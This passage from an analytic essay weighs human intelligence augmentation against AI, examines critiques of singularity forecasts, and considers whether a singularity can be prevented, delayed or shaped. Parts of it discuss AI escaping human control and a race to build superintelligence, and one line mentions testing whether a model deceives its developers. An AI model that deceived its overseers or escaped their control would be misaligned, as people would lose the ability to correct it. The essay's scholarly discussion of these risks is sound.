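Munkittrick expected interfaces to improve in small steps, which would keep any augmented person from becoming much more intelligent than the others. Vinge was less confident. In his 1998 reply to critics, *Singularity*, he granted that IA might develop slowly, but thought it might be explosive once it happened. He also thought it could "sneak up on us" from research that had not seemed relevant.

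Even without an explosion, the effect of unequal access depends on the pace of change. Suppose augmented abilities double every *D* years, and the first users get each improvement *L* years before everyone else. Their abilities are then 2^(*L*/*D*) times other people's. With a five-year lead, the ratio is about 1.2 if abilities double every 20 years, 2 if every five years, and 32 if every year. If progress were fast, a delay that society tolerates for a new medicine could therefore turn the first users of intelligence augmentation into a ruling class.

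The usual reply is that new technology gets cheaper. Mobile phones began as luxuries and reached billions of people within a few decades. Governments could also pay for enhancement, as many pay for schooling and vaccines. This would work if the delay shrank as quickly as the doubling time. But brain surgery needs surgeons and hospital beds, which do not get cheaper as quickly as electronics.

*AI as IA* (2025), a review of ways to use AI for human enhancement, lists fair access among the concerns that apply to all of them, along with privacy and devices that don't work as promised. Genetic enhancement also raises the question of fair access. According to Mother Jones (2026), the idea of using exceptionally intelligent children to protect humanity from AI has attracted money from the same billionaires who funded the AI boom. Early private funding lets a few people decide which traits researchers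 pursue first, though it doesn't prove that a technology will stay exclusive, and it often pays for the work that later makes a product cheap.

### Whose consent?

Munkittrick considered informed consent enough to remove the ethical problem. Yet a person can agree to an operation without having much choice about it. In Kitamura's model, people want to protect their identity and autonomy, so they accept only as much augmentation as they need to keep up with AI. That amount keeps rising as AI improves. Nobody forces anyone to have an implant, but each person who refuses falls further behind. *AI as IA* similarly predicts that the case for fusing people with machines will strengthen as AI makes people obsolete at work and even in moral deliberation.

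Economic pressure does not always invalidate consent. People learn to read or drive partly because life is difficult without those skills, and few would call that coercion. Valid consent seems to depend on whether someone who refuses augmentation can still live decently. If refusal meant poverty, a signed consent form would be weak evidence that the person had chosen freely.

Consent also covers only the person who undergoes the change. Volunteers can accept risks to their own brains, but even if they all give fully informed consent, they could still become a sinister elite that rules over people who never agreed to that risk.

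Embryos cannot consent. Defenders of genetic enhancement answer that no child has ever chosen its genes, and that parents already make many irreversible decisions for their children. This answer is stronger for selecting embryos than for editing them. A child born from a selected embryo would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard to say that the selection made the child worse off, a point Parfit made famous. Editing, however, alters an embryo that might have developed anyway, so a person harmed by a mistake could reasonably complain.

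The motive for enhancing children also matters. Pearce expects parents to choose traits that bring success, because hardly anyone would want a child who was depressed and of low status. The project that Mother Jones describes has a further purpose. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in 2024 to make the case for editing embryos, hopes that some of these more intelligent people will work out how to keep AI from endangering humanity. Such children would be born with others already hoping they would do this work. The best reply is that nobody would force them to, and that with enough gifted people some would choose to do it, as some people do now.

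### Who would be in charge?

A person at the centre of a powerful system is in charge only if their judgement makes a difference. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) discusses proposals to measure amplification by the ratio of the machine's mental work to the human's. The ratio is 9 when the machine does nine-tenths of the work and 999 when it does 999 parts in a thousand. Measured amplification therefore keeps rising as the human share approaches zero, until there is no human left to augment. The paper also distinguishes handing over routine work, which frees people to think, from handing over judgement, which erodes the ability they need to supervise the machine.

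*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to avoid this by developing AI that does research with people instead of replacing them. It imagines a world where humans are always a necessary but "maximally augmented" part of every kind of decision. This aim fits the control reading well. But keeping people necessary would take deliberate effort once a system without them worked faster.

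Another problem with implants is that someone else may control the hardware. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received an experimental brain implant that warned her of approaching seizures. She came to feel it was part of her. When NeuroVista, the company behind it, ran out of money, she and her husband tried to buy the device, but she had to have it removed. Munkittrick counted such attachment as an advantage, but for Leggett it made losing the device worse.

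Brain implants could also be hacked. In 2017 American regulators approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because a nearby attacker could have changed their settings or drained their batteries, though nobody is known to have harmed a patient this way. An implant that reads from the brain could leak private information, and one that also writes to it, as a blended mind would require, could affect the person's choices. Deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease with electric current, has made some patients manic or reckless until doctors adjusted it.

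Laws could give patients ownership of their implants, require companies to fund long-term support and ban remote changes without the user's approval. These are ordinary regulatory tasks, and probably easier than verifying the goals of a superintelligent machine. Such laws would protect users from companies and criminals, but would not help a user who approved every suggestion from software they could no longer understand.

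### The race between AI and IA

Eden describes the AI and IA scenarios as competitors in a race. Even if augmentation were safer, it would protect people only if augmented humans arrived first, could keep pace with AI, or could help to control it.

Elon Musk argues for merging with AI mainly so that humans can keep pace with it. At a Neuralink presentation in 2019, he said that even benign AI would leave humans behind, and that a fast enough link to the brain would let them choose to go along with it. He regards people with phones as cyborgs already, limited by how slowly they type. He also told the writer Tim Urban in 2017 that spreading the power of AI among many people would stop governments and large companies from monopolising it. This is a serious answer to the fear of an elite, but it depends on wide access and on a link that does more than speed up typing.

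Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against building superintelligence, support human augmentation, but on the book's website they answer "No" to the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would build the racing car long before. They add that screens already carry information into the brain quite efficiently, and that to do much better, an implant would have to connect with a person's existing beliefs and skills, which nobody knows how to do.

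Ord's work on generation time, the time one round of improvement takes, helps to make the comparison more exact. Ord applies it only to AI, so extending it to the other routes is an inference, and the times below are rough. In Ord's analysis,

doubling time = generation time / log₂(gain per round)

If AI improved by 10% every six months, its ability would double about every 3.6 years. The table shows how much improvement each round of the other routes would need to match that rate.

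| Route | Rough generation time | Gain needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new AI model | 6 months | 1.1 times |
| Designing a new implant | 8 years | 4.6 times |
| Human births | 25 years | 117 times |
| Brain emulation | Similar to software, once one exists | About 1.1 times, for a six-month round |

Neuralink took about eight years from its founding to its first human implant, and 25 years is long enough for a child to grow up and train as a researcher. The 10% figure is only an illustration, but a faster rate for AI would make the slower routes look worse.

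Ordinary researchers can improve implants or embryo selection without waiting for enhanced colleagues, so these technologies may advance faster than the table suggests. AI may help too. But an intelligence explosion by this route would need enhanced people to find better ways to enhance people, and the long generation times apply to that feedback loop. Pearce, who favours the biological route, also calls genetic engineering of future generations "a comparatively slow process".

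Emulations are the exception because they are software. Engineers could copy one, run it faster and test a change within days. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection, points out that a sped-up human mind would still have to wait for experiments and slower colleagues, but so would an AI. The obstacle is creating the first human emulation.

### The brain as the slow part

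A person joined to a computer would benefit from each improvement in AI without waiting for a new generation of people. But the person's brain would not improve, so it would end up limiting the combined mind. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) applies this bottleneck argument to the whole economy, where the input that improves most slowly ends up limiting growth.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, likewise expects that keeping up would eventually mean giving up the biological brain. He suspects that enhancing the brain without replacing it would be at most the first stage of an intelligence explosion. This creates a dilemma for the safety case, because enhancements that keep the brain give the most assurance that the result is still human, but they also fall behind. Replacing the brain to keep up raises all the doubts about whether an upload is conscious and whether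 it is the same person.

Easy improvements may also run out. In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Hanson notes that schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so further schooling eventually brings less benefit, and that factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. In his most relevant example, computers had made chip designers far more capable over several decades, which is IA in Vinge's sense, yet Moore's law did not speed up, because the chips became harder to design. AIs that do research can offset this difficulty by running more copies of themselves, while each additional augmented human needs a body, an education and perhaps surgery.

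Research on augmentation could also speed up AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if scientists began to work out how the brain stores beliefs and experiences, AI researchers might exploit a half-understood version before anyone had a useful implant. A LessWrong post, *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, argues that if silicon attached to neurons could make someone superintelligent, the silicon could be a superintelligence without the person. This probably doesn't follow, because the combination might depend on abilities that only the brain supplied. The general worry has some precedent, since artificial neural networks took their basic idea from neurons. But most recent progress in AI has come from more computing power, more data and better training methods, so brain research may now have less to add.

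### Delaying AI until people are more capable

Many of those who still favour augmentation want AI developers to stop, so that people with enhanced intelligence have time to work out how to build AI whose goals are compatible with human interests (the alignment problem). They don't expect enhanced humans to outpace AI. Yudkowsky and Soares call augmentation "no substitute for putting a halt to AI R&D".

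The argument for augmenting humans is partly about judgement. *Why would making humans smarter help?* says that the alignment problem looks solvable, but that people are not intelligent enough for their belief in a solution to be good evidence that it works. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same website, suggests that researchers "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might recognise their own blind spots and find a method that works the first time. Even if they failed, they might design better treaties, policies and professional rules.

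This proposal avoids much of the safety case's weakness. It needs people somewhat more capable than any alive today, but they wouldn't have to match a superintelligence, and they could remain recognisably human, with human values and ordinary lifespans. The LessWrong critic asks how a person with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000, but under this plan that person would work out how to build the AI safely before it exists.

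Augmenting humans could still backfire, because it would also produce more capable AI developers. Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that human intelligence amplification is likely to reduce the risk of human extinction overall, but he leaves the ways it might increase that risk for later parts. Intelligence does not by itself make people cautious, and many of today's AI developers are exceptionally intelligent. Advocates of augmentation need a reason to think it would improve people's judgement about danger at least as much as their ability to create it.

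The most common objection is that augmentation would take too long. A child selected as an embryo in 2026 would turn 20 in about 2046. Mother Jones reports that Benson-Tilsen sees around a 20% chance of AI becoming a threat to human survival by 2050, which he thinks leaves time. *New cause area*, a post on the EA Forum, argues against being more than 80% confident that artificial general intelligence will arrive within 15 years. It agrees that delaying AI is the top priority, but adds that "in the long run, you still need an out", and that finding one in 40 years instead of 50 would be valuable.

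If an international ban on advanced AI had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 45% chance of lasting 40 years and a 36% chance of lasting 50. With a 5% annual chance of collapse, the figures would be 13% and 8%. Speeding up enhancement by a decade would therefore make the ban more likely to last long enough in both cases, but at the 5% rate it would probably still collapse before the enhanced researchers had finished their work.

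## Whether singularity predictions are science, speculation or faith

A plan to delay AI for forty years, or to wait for a generation of enhanced researchers, depends on forecasts of when superintelligence could arrive. Critics doubt that such forecasts deserve much weight. They make four complaints:

- forecasters have too little evidence for their predictions;
- belief in a singularity works like a religion;
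- the story serves powerful companies and draws attention away from harms that AI already causes;
- people who discuss a singularity start from a mere possibility and end up treating it as a fact.

Each complaint needs its own answer. For example, a badly supported prediction may have nothing to do with religion, and a prediction that suits a company may still come true.

### Stross's three arguments

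Charles Stross has written novels about the singularity, and some readers took him for a believer. In *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), he put the singularity in the same category as Santa Claus. He admitted he could not prove it would never happen, but he thought it unlikely.

Stross argued first against human-equivalent AI, which he saw as a necessary step towards superintelligence. Human intelligence arises from the human body, and evolution preserved it because it helped primates survive. Such advantages are of little use to a machine or to the people who pay for it. Stross did not want a self-driving car that would argue with him about where to go. He also thought society might restrict the research on ethical grounds, much as it restricts destructive research on human embryos, because shutting down a conscious program might be murder.

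Stross preferred an idea from another novelist, Karl Schroeder, in which engineers attach an AI's sense of self to the person it serves, so that it treats that person's needs as its own. Stross thought such an AI would be extremely unlikely to raise its own intelligence and change its motives.

Second, he considered uploading possible but likely to start "a holy war to end holy wars", because a successful upload would challenge the belief that people have immortal souls. He also suspected that simulating a mind would be easier than simulating the body and surroundings it evolved to live in. Third, he dismissed the idea that people already live in a computer simulation, because nobody inside one could test it.

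The argument about simulation has almost no bearing on the singularity, since AI could improve itself in a simulated world too. The argument about uploading leaves other routes open, and religious opposition in some countries would not stop research everywhere. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, called the post "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He accepted that unmodified uploads would eventually lose out to other kinds of mind, but pointed out that this does not establish whether uploads will arrive before powerful AI or how long they would dominate.

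The case therefore depends on the first argument, and most replies focused on it. Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel both answered Stross. In Munkittrick's summary, they argued that general intelligence does not have to work or arise the way human intelligence did. Anissimov noted that engineers did not copy birds to build aircraft or fish to build submarines. The Forbes blogger Alex Knapp, quoted in Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2*, called this "magical thinking" because nobody knew enough about human thought to say how to work around it. Knapp later apologised for the phrase but not the objection.

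Anissimov and Goertzel were right on this point. Developers built today's AI without copying a brain, and without understanding in detail how people or their own models think. But this does not show that such AI will lead to a singularity. In an earlier reply to Stross, quoted in Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* (2009), Anissimov called the singularity "a very likely event" for every intelligent species that survives long enough to enhance its own intelligence. Humans are the only species we know of that might qualify, and we have not had a singularity yet, so no observed case supports his claim.

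Stross was partly right about what customers want. Companies mostly sell AI as an assistant that follows instructions, which fits his prediction of "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". But he wrongly assumed that a servant could not take part in an intelligence explosion. An assistant can help improve AI without ambitions of its own if its owner tells it to do AI research, and the leading laboratories now use their assistants this way.

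### The record of forecasts

Advocates of the singularity have often given dates, so we can compare their predictions with events.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years; a singularity between 2005 and 2030 | The 30 years ended in 2023; the wider period has four years left |
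| Yudkowsky | 1996 | A singularity by 2021 | Wrong, and he had already dropped it |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045 | Neither date has arrived |

Vinge's thirty-year prediction is the hardest to score. Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, calls it "remarkably prescient" because ChatGPT and similar language models became public at about the right time. That is generous, since the ChatGPT of 2023 wrote fluently but was nowhere near superhuman in most fields. Vinge's defenders could reply that he predicted only the "means" to create superhuman intelligence, which might refer to computers and methods that engineers had yet to exploit. But the prediction is not very demanding if its success depends on how one word is read.

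In his 2010 talk notes, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge stood by his predicted dates and called a singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. Excluding catastrophes is reasonable, since a nuclear war could stop AI research, but it makes the forecast even harder to prove wrong.

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI looks much less far-fetched than it did in 2005, although current models still cannot do most whole jobs reliably. His forecasts about the brain have fared worse. According to *Whose Singularity?* (Davis, 2021), he expected that by the 2020s or 2030s scientists would have reverse-engineered the entire human brain and tiny robots would be working inside it. So far researchers have mapped less than a millionth of a human brain in detail.

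Good's and Yudkowsky's failed predictions show that clever people can be badly wrong about dates, but they are weaker evidence about whether a singularity will happen at all. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, nevertheless argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of one. This argument is good against anyone who expected an explosion by 2000 or 2021, but much weaker against Good's theory, in which the process begins only when machines are at least as good as people at designing machines. Until then, believers and sceptics alike would expect no explosion.

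El Louadi also points to diminishing returns. Annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion. But scores are capped at 100%, and a smaller gain near that cap can eliminate a larger share of a model's errors. A model that goes from 44% to 60% eliminates 29% of its errors, while one that goes from 90% to 93.6% eliminates 36%.

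### Sceptics have made bad predictions too

In the mid-2010s, Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who taught at Singularity University, wrote in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that a singularity would not come "anytime soon". His reason was that few people were working on strong AI, because they had little incentive to. The spending figures that El Louadi uses to argue against the singularity show how thoroughly that has changed.

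Knapp argued in 2011 that grandmasters could still beat computers at chess because computers were hopeless at long-term strategy. He also expected the lack of a science of intelligence to hold back AI for centuries. The best chess programs now outclass every human, and AI has advanced rapidly without such a science.

El Louadi's description of AI models as "narrow" became outdated even faster. He wrote in November 2025, and by September 2026, as Live Science reported, AI agents at OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a computer-checked proof. He also wrote that no leading model had devised a new AI architecture without its creators supplying the idea. Results in mathematics do not refute that claim, which was about AI research, and he is still right that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion.

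The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) questioned whether technology was accelerating at all. In *Singular Simplicity*, he compared his life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen the rise of information technology and the contraceptive pill, but little else that mattered as much.

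The comparison helps correct charts that show everything speeding up at once, but it is not evidence against an intelligence explosion, which requires acceleration only in AI. Household life could change slowly for fifty years while one technology improved quickly enough to transform it in the following ten.

Nordmann also explained why Moore's law is a poor model for other technologies. The trend lasted partly because chip companies adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep up with it. Medical diagnosis has no comparable plan. A chip that takes more measurements from a drop of blood will not bring equally rapid progress in medicine if doctors already have more data than they can use.

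Some sceptics have made few claims that events could have disproved so far. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson based his doubts on human behaviour. He saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" where Kurzweil saw steady progress, and thought that malice, stupidity and greed might undo them across the whole planet. Chalmers would count such a collapse as a defeater. The failures of cruder scepticism don't refute Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth either, because he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach the human level.

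Neither advocates nor sceptics have a record that justifies much confidence in their predictions. Advocates have tended to expect superintelligence too early, and sceptics have repeatedly said that AI would not do certain things for a very long time when it went on to do them within a few years. A forecaster who learned from both mistakes would give a wide range of dates for superintelligence.

### Does belief in a singularity work like a religion?

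Critics often call the singularity "the Rapture of the Nerds", a reference to some Christians' belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven. According to Eden, many critics, including the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, see the singularity as a religious idea.

Mareš finds four elements of myth in stories about the singularity: a prophecy, a crisis in which humans lose their special position, a period of transformation, and salvation in a posthuman existence. He describes the transformation using the anthropologist Victor Turner's concept of liminality, the stage of a ritual in which people have left their old status but not yet gained a new one. He sees the hope of escaping death as the core of the story and Kurzweil as its prophet.

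These parallels help to explain why the idea appeals to people, as Mareš intended. He says that the story works as a myth whether or not a singularity occurs, so his analysis gives no reason to think that one will not occur.

A belief can have religious roots and still be true. Johannes Kepler was drawn to a Sun-centred system partly because he saw the Sun as an image of God, and he was right that the planets orbit the Sun. Vinge answered the "Rapture" charge by noting that one of his routes to the singularity, a world full of tiny networked processors, resembles animism (the belief that objects have spirits) more than an apocalypse. He thought one could find religious analogies "in all directions" because technology had begun to touch on deep questions about the mind.

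The origin of a belief matters when the belief is used as evidence. Suppose that a wish to live forever would lead 80% of some group to expect a singularity, whether or not one was coming. We would then learn nothing about the future from finding that 80% of them expect it. Surveys of enthusiasts therefore deserve little weight, but the strength of an argument with stated premises does not depend on how many people accept it or why they do.

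In *Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic*, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues more directly accused people who believe in the singularity of fideism, or relying on faith instead of reason. They argued that the case for a singularity met the standards of neither logical proof nor empirical evidence, though they did not claim that one would never happen.

Commenters on a LessWrong post, *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, objected that if the arguments for a singularity are bad, critics should say what is wrong with them. The label "fideist" adds nothing to such criticism. It is also a poor fit for anyone who gives reasons and changes their mind when the reasons fail. Accepting a weak argument is a mistake in reasoning, which is not the same as believing without reasons.

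The accusation is fairer when people use the singularity to dismiss every objection. Futurismic's collection of posts on the subject quotes a transhumanist writer, Extropia DaSilva, who compares it to the *deus ex machina* of ancient drama, a god who arrives at the end to rescue a hopeless plot. If someone doubts that people can defeat ageing or upload their minds within a generation, an enthusiast can reply that a superintelligence will work out how. If the idea conflicts with known physics, the enthusiast can reply that the superintelligence might discover new physics, so no evidence could count against a belief held in this way.

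Davis makes a similar complaint about futurists, who have postponed human-level AI since the 1940s. He compares them to the Christian broadcaster Harold Camping, who predicted that the world would end on 21 May 2011 and, when it did not, moved the date to October. But changing a date is not itself a sign of faith. Engineers do it when a project runs late, and a change should be judged by whether new evidence led to it. Anyone can test what AI can do this year that it could not do last year, but Camping had no independent measure of how close the end was. The comparison also fits Kurzweil poorly, because he has kept to 2029 and 2045 for two decades.

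### Whose interests does the story serve?

Davis is mainly concerned with power. He argues that futurists present AI as an evolutionary force beyond human control, when particular people develop it for particular purposes. The promise of immortality through technology gives wealthy executives a personal motive, and the apparent inevitability of the process hides their choices. Davis thinks the eventual result could be "corporate sovereignty", in which companies rather than democratic governments have final authority over social life.

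Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the ambition to build general AI to a group of related movements they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some like-minded critics regard talk of uncontrollable AI as a political manoeuvre.

Grouping these movements together helps show their shared history but hides their disagreements. Kurzweil looks forward to merging with AI, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, which would badly hurt any company that profits from Kurzweil's optimism.

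Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) studied how academics write about existential risk from AI, meaning a risk to the survival or future of humanity. In September 2024 they searched two large scholarly databases and got 233 results, of which they analysed 81 after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit. Many of these papers defined a dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, and many made bold claims with little support. Few discussed who owns the computers that AI depends on, or how politics and large technology companies shape its use.

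This criticism of those papers is fair, but Good's argument does not require a conscious machine, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. Bareis and colleagues also chose only peer-reviewed papers, which left out many of the best-known arguments because, by their own account, blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate.

Some critics worry that attention to speculative dangers diverts intellectual, regulatory and material resources from present ones, such as the power of large companies and AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups. They call the speculative dangers "wishful worries", a borrowed term for problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones people face now. El Louadi adds that leading companies may present themselves as the only ones able to prevent an apocalypse, and so escape regulation on competition and privacy.

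Bareis and colleagues give the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. They object to its alarmist language about models that did not yet exist, but by their own description it would have created an oversight board, required safety testing and made large AI companies legally liable. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which they would have had little reason to do if talk of catastrophe mainly served big companies.

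Dismissing the danger can also serve commercial interests. Eden mentions an American think tank that called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for their warnings about AI. Interests on either side are a reason to check a claim carefully and ask who paid for the research behind it, but they don't show whether the claim is true.

Researchers can, however, test the claim about diversion. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed some participants headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence about the public, but it does not cover legislators or research funders, who have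 to divide limited time and money.

Some measures would help with both kinds of harm. Outside testers can find out whether a model discriminates against job applicants or deceives its developers, and legal liability gives companies a reason to prevent either. Other measures draw on the same limited resources. If a regulator assigns more inspectors to police software, it has fewer to examine the largest AI models. In such cases, critics and defenders have to compare the two harms, including how likely each is.

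El Louadi tries to settle the comparison by separating "observable" risks from "speculative" ones. Yet the observable harms he lists include more than 300 million jobs at risk, which is also a forecast. It may be better supported than a forecast of the end of humanity, but the difference is one of degree.

### When "if" becomes "then"

Nordmann's best-known criticism is of how people reason about imagined technologies. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes sentences that begin with a possible development and end with a consequence that demands attention now. The development looks improbable in the first half of the sentence but seems inevitable by the second.

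His clearest example is ageing. If scientists could stop people from ageing, withholding the treatment might be comparable to murder. Some advocates drop the condition and claim that anyone who now doubts or opposes the research is complicit in murder, although nobody has shown that the research can succeed.

Probabilities make the mistake easy to see. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a technology for greatly enhancing intelligence will arrive within some period, and an 80% chance that, if it does, it will divide society into castes. The chance of a divided society by this route is

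0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 4%

Someone who forgets the "if" will talk as though the chance were 80%, which is twenty times too high.

Nordmann also argues that ethical attention is scarce, so people should not spend it on futures that are not credible. He adds that questions about beings without human limits may not be intelligible, because we have no clear idea of what we are asking about. He does not object to studying enhancements that already exist, such as glasses or cosmetic surgery. He thinks discussion of new technology should begin by asking what it can actually do.

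Scarce attention is a weaker reason to set aside unlikely dangers than it seems. People buy fire insurance even though their houses will probably never burn down. If one danger is a hundred times less likely than another but a thousand times worse, its expected harm is ten times greater. Ethicists who waited for each technology to arrive would also be unable to advise researchers who were still deciding what to build.

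But this reply needs a limit, because anyone can invent a future so terrible that even a minute probability of it seems to outweigh everything else. Speculation is useful only if someone can give reasons for the probability. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen tries to give such reasons by dividing the prediction into steps. He thinks a reasonable person could put the probability of human-level AI anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. An estimate of 0.01 would require an insight into human thought that he doubts anyone has.

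If an argument has three steps, and each has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 given the ones before it, the probability of the conclusion lies between 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or from 0.1% to about 73%. The calculation doesn't establish what anyone should believe, but two people who disagree about the result can use it to find out which step they disagree about.

Chalmers defends formal argument on similar grounds. He thinks the stakes are so high that even a small chance of a singularity would justify thinking about it in advance. His own argument avoids the mistake Nordmann describes by stating its conditions, including the proviso "absent defeaters". Someone may still repeat the conclusion without the conditions, but that is a reason to quote Chalmers accurately rather than to stop making such arguments.

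Another approach is to consider several possible futures rather than predict one. Schroeder (2011), in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, describes foresight as "designing against surprise". Planners usually develop a set of scenarios, often four, and prepare for several of them. They try to avoid the "default future", the one everybody assumes will happen. A singularity can be a useful scenario in such a set, but it raises Nordmann's problem again if it is the only one.

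Eden complains that many critics ridicule arguments instead of engaging with them, or attack the plots of films such as *The Terminator*, in which a hostile machine sends robots to hunt people down. Serious writers mostly warn about indifferent machines and reject the idea of a spontaneous robot uprising. To encourage a proper debate, Eden and other editors published a volume on the singularity that paired each essay with a reply from a known critic.

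Eden also reports that nobody who took part in the conference sessions he organised in 2009 and 2010 thought people should ignore the risks of AI. That proves little, since people who considered the subject absurd probably stayed away. He can be dismissive himself, and ends by warning against leaving the matter to "pundits, amateurs, and opinionated philistines". Critics who suspect he means them are unlikely to be persuaded.

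### Do the criticisms apply equally to AI and augmentation?

Nordmann's *If and Then* is mainly about human enhancement, including links between brains and machines, but one of its examples concerns AI. Some people argued that if machines came to act increasingly on their own, criminal law would have to hold them responsible. That was a remote possibility in 2007, but the question was worth thinking about early. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so courts and legislators have to decide who is responsible when an agent causes harm, even if few of them want to prosecute the agent.

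Writing about AI that does research no longer depends on a large assumption, but writing about enhanced people as a new ruling class still does, because no implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent than everyone else. Superintelligence remains hypothetical in both cases.

Brain–computer interfaces are a more exact comparison. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann reported that people could send a computer 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, per minute in 2006. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected the technology to match the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann called this wishful thinking, partly because users had to concentrate hard to send each bit.

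He was right about the date. In the 2024 study at the University of California, Davis, a man with an implant reached about 32 words a minute, only a fifth of the speed of ordinary conversation. But that is roughly 160 letters a minute, 32 times the 2006 figure. The enthusiasts expected too much, but anyone who dismissed the whole field would have missed a large improvement for people who cannot speak.

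The comparison with religion also applies more strongly to augmentation than to AI. Uploading and merging with machines offer people a personal escape from ageing and death, which Mareš considers the central element. Warnings that an indifferent AI could wipe out humanity resemble prophecies of apocalypse, but most of them promise no salvation, so a wish for immortality cannot explain why people believe them. Fear and the attraction of a dramatic story might.

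In 2010 Vinge observed that enthusiasts had concentrated for twenty years on "human-centered possibilities" such as intelligence amplification and uploading, and that many saw amplification as a safe and comforting path. He thought these were only part of what was coming. Hoping for one route is not evidence that it will arrive first, and people who find a prediction comforting have a reason to examine it more strictly.

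Embryo selection is the main exception, because researchers can already test its advocates' more modest predictions against data on siblings. Those tests support a gain of a few IQ points from one round of selection, but the larger hopes for genetic enhancement remain speculative.

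## Whether a singularity can be steered at all

Forecasting a singularity has little practical use unless people can influence whether it happens or what follows. They could try this in four ways.

| Kind of steering | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing | No singularity ever happens | A permanent worldwide ban on building superintelligent machines |
| Delaying | A singularity happens later or more slowly | Pausing to study each generation of AI before allowing the next |
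| Choosing the route | One kind of superintelligence arrives before another | Funding brain emulation ahead of AI that resembles no human mind |
| Shaping the result | Whatever arrives turns out better for people | Giving the first systems goals that include human survival |

Chalmers calls one form of delay a "cautious intelligence explosion". Engineers would give the first human-level systems a strong aversion to creating successors. People could then study these systems for as long as they liked before deciding whether to build a more intelligent generation, which would have the same aversion.

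An argument against one kind of steering may not apply to the others. Even if someone proved that no ban can last forever, a ban might still last thirty years, and that might be long enough to affect which technology arrives first. The four aims can also conflict. If only the careful developers agree to wait, they may delay a singularity but leave the careless ones to shape it.

### Vinge's inevitability argument

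Vinge states the best-known argument against prevention in *The Coming Technological Singularity*: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argues that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. In his view, progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He also argues that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable, so competitors would favour the more dangerous version.

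Chalmers discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI from surpassing people, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build such AI first.

This reasoning depends on how dangerous the competitors think the technology is. Suppose two countries each value winning the race at +10, losing it at −10, neither building the machine at 0, and a catastrophe in which the machine escapes all control at −100. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The table shows one country's expected value for different chances of catastrophe if anyone builds.

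| Chance of catastrophe | This country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −14.5 |
| 5% | Build | +4.5 | −5 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −28 |
| 20% | Build | −12 | −20 |

At a 5% risk, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore build, and each has an expected payoff of −5, although both would have preferred 0. At a 20% risk, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back and to build if its rival builds. With these invented values, building stops being the better choice in every case at a risk of one in eleven, or about 9%.

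Vinge's argument works well for governments that consider the danger small. It is weaker for the terrified governments he describes, since they would not want to win such a race. They would join it only if they could not be confident that the others had stopped.

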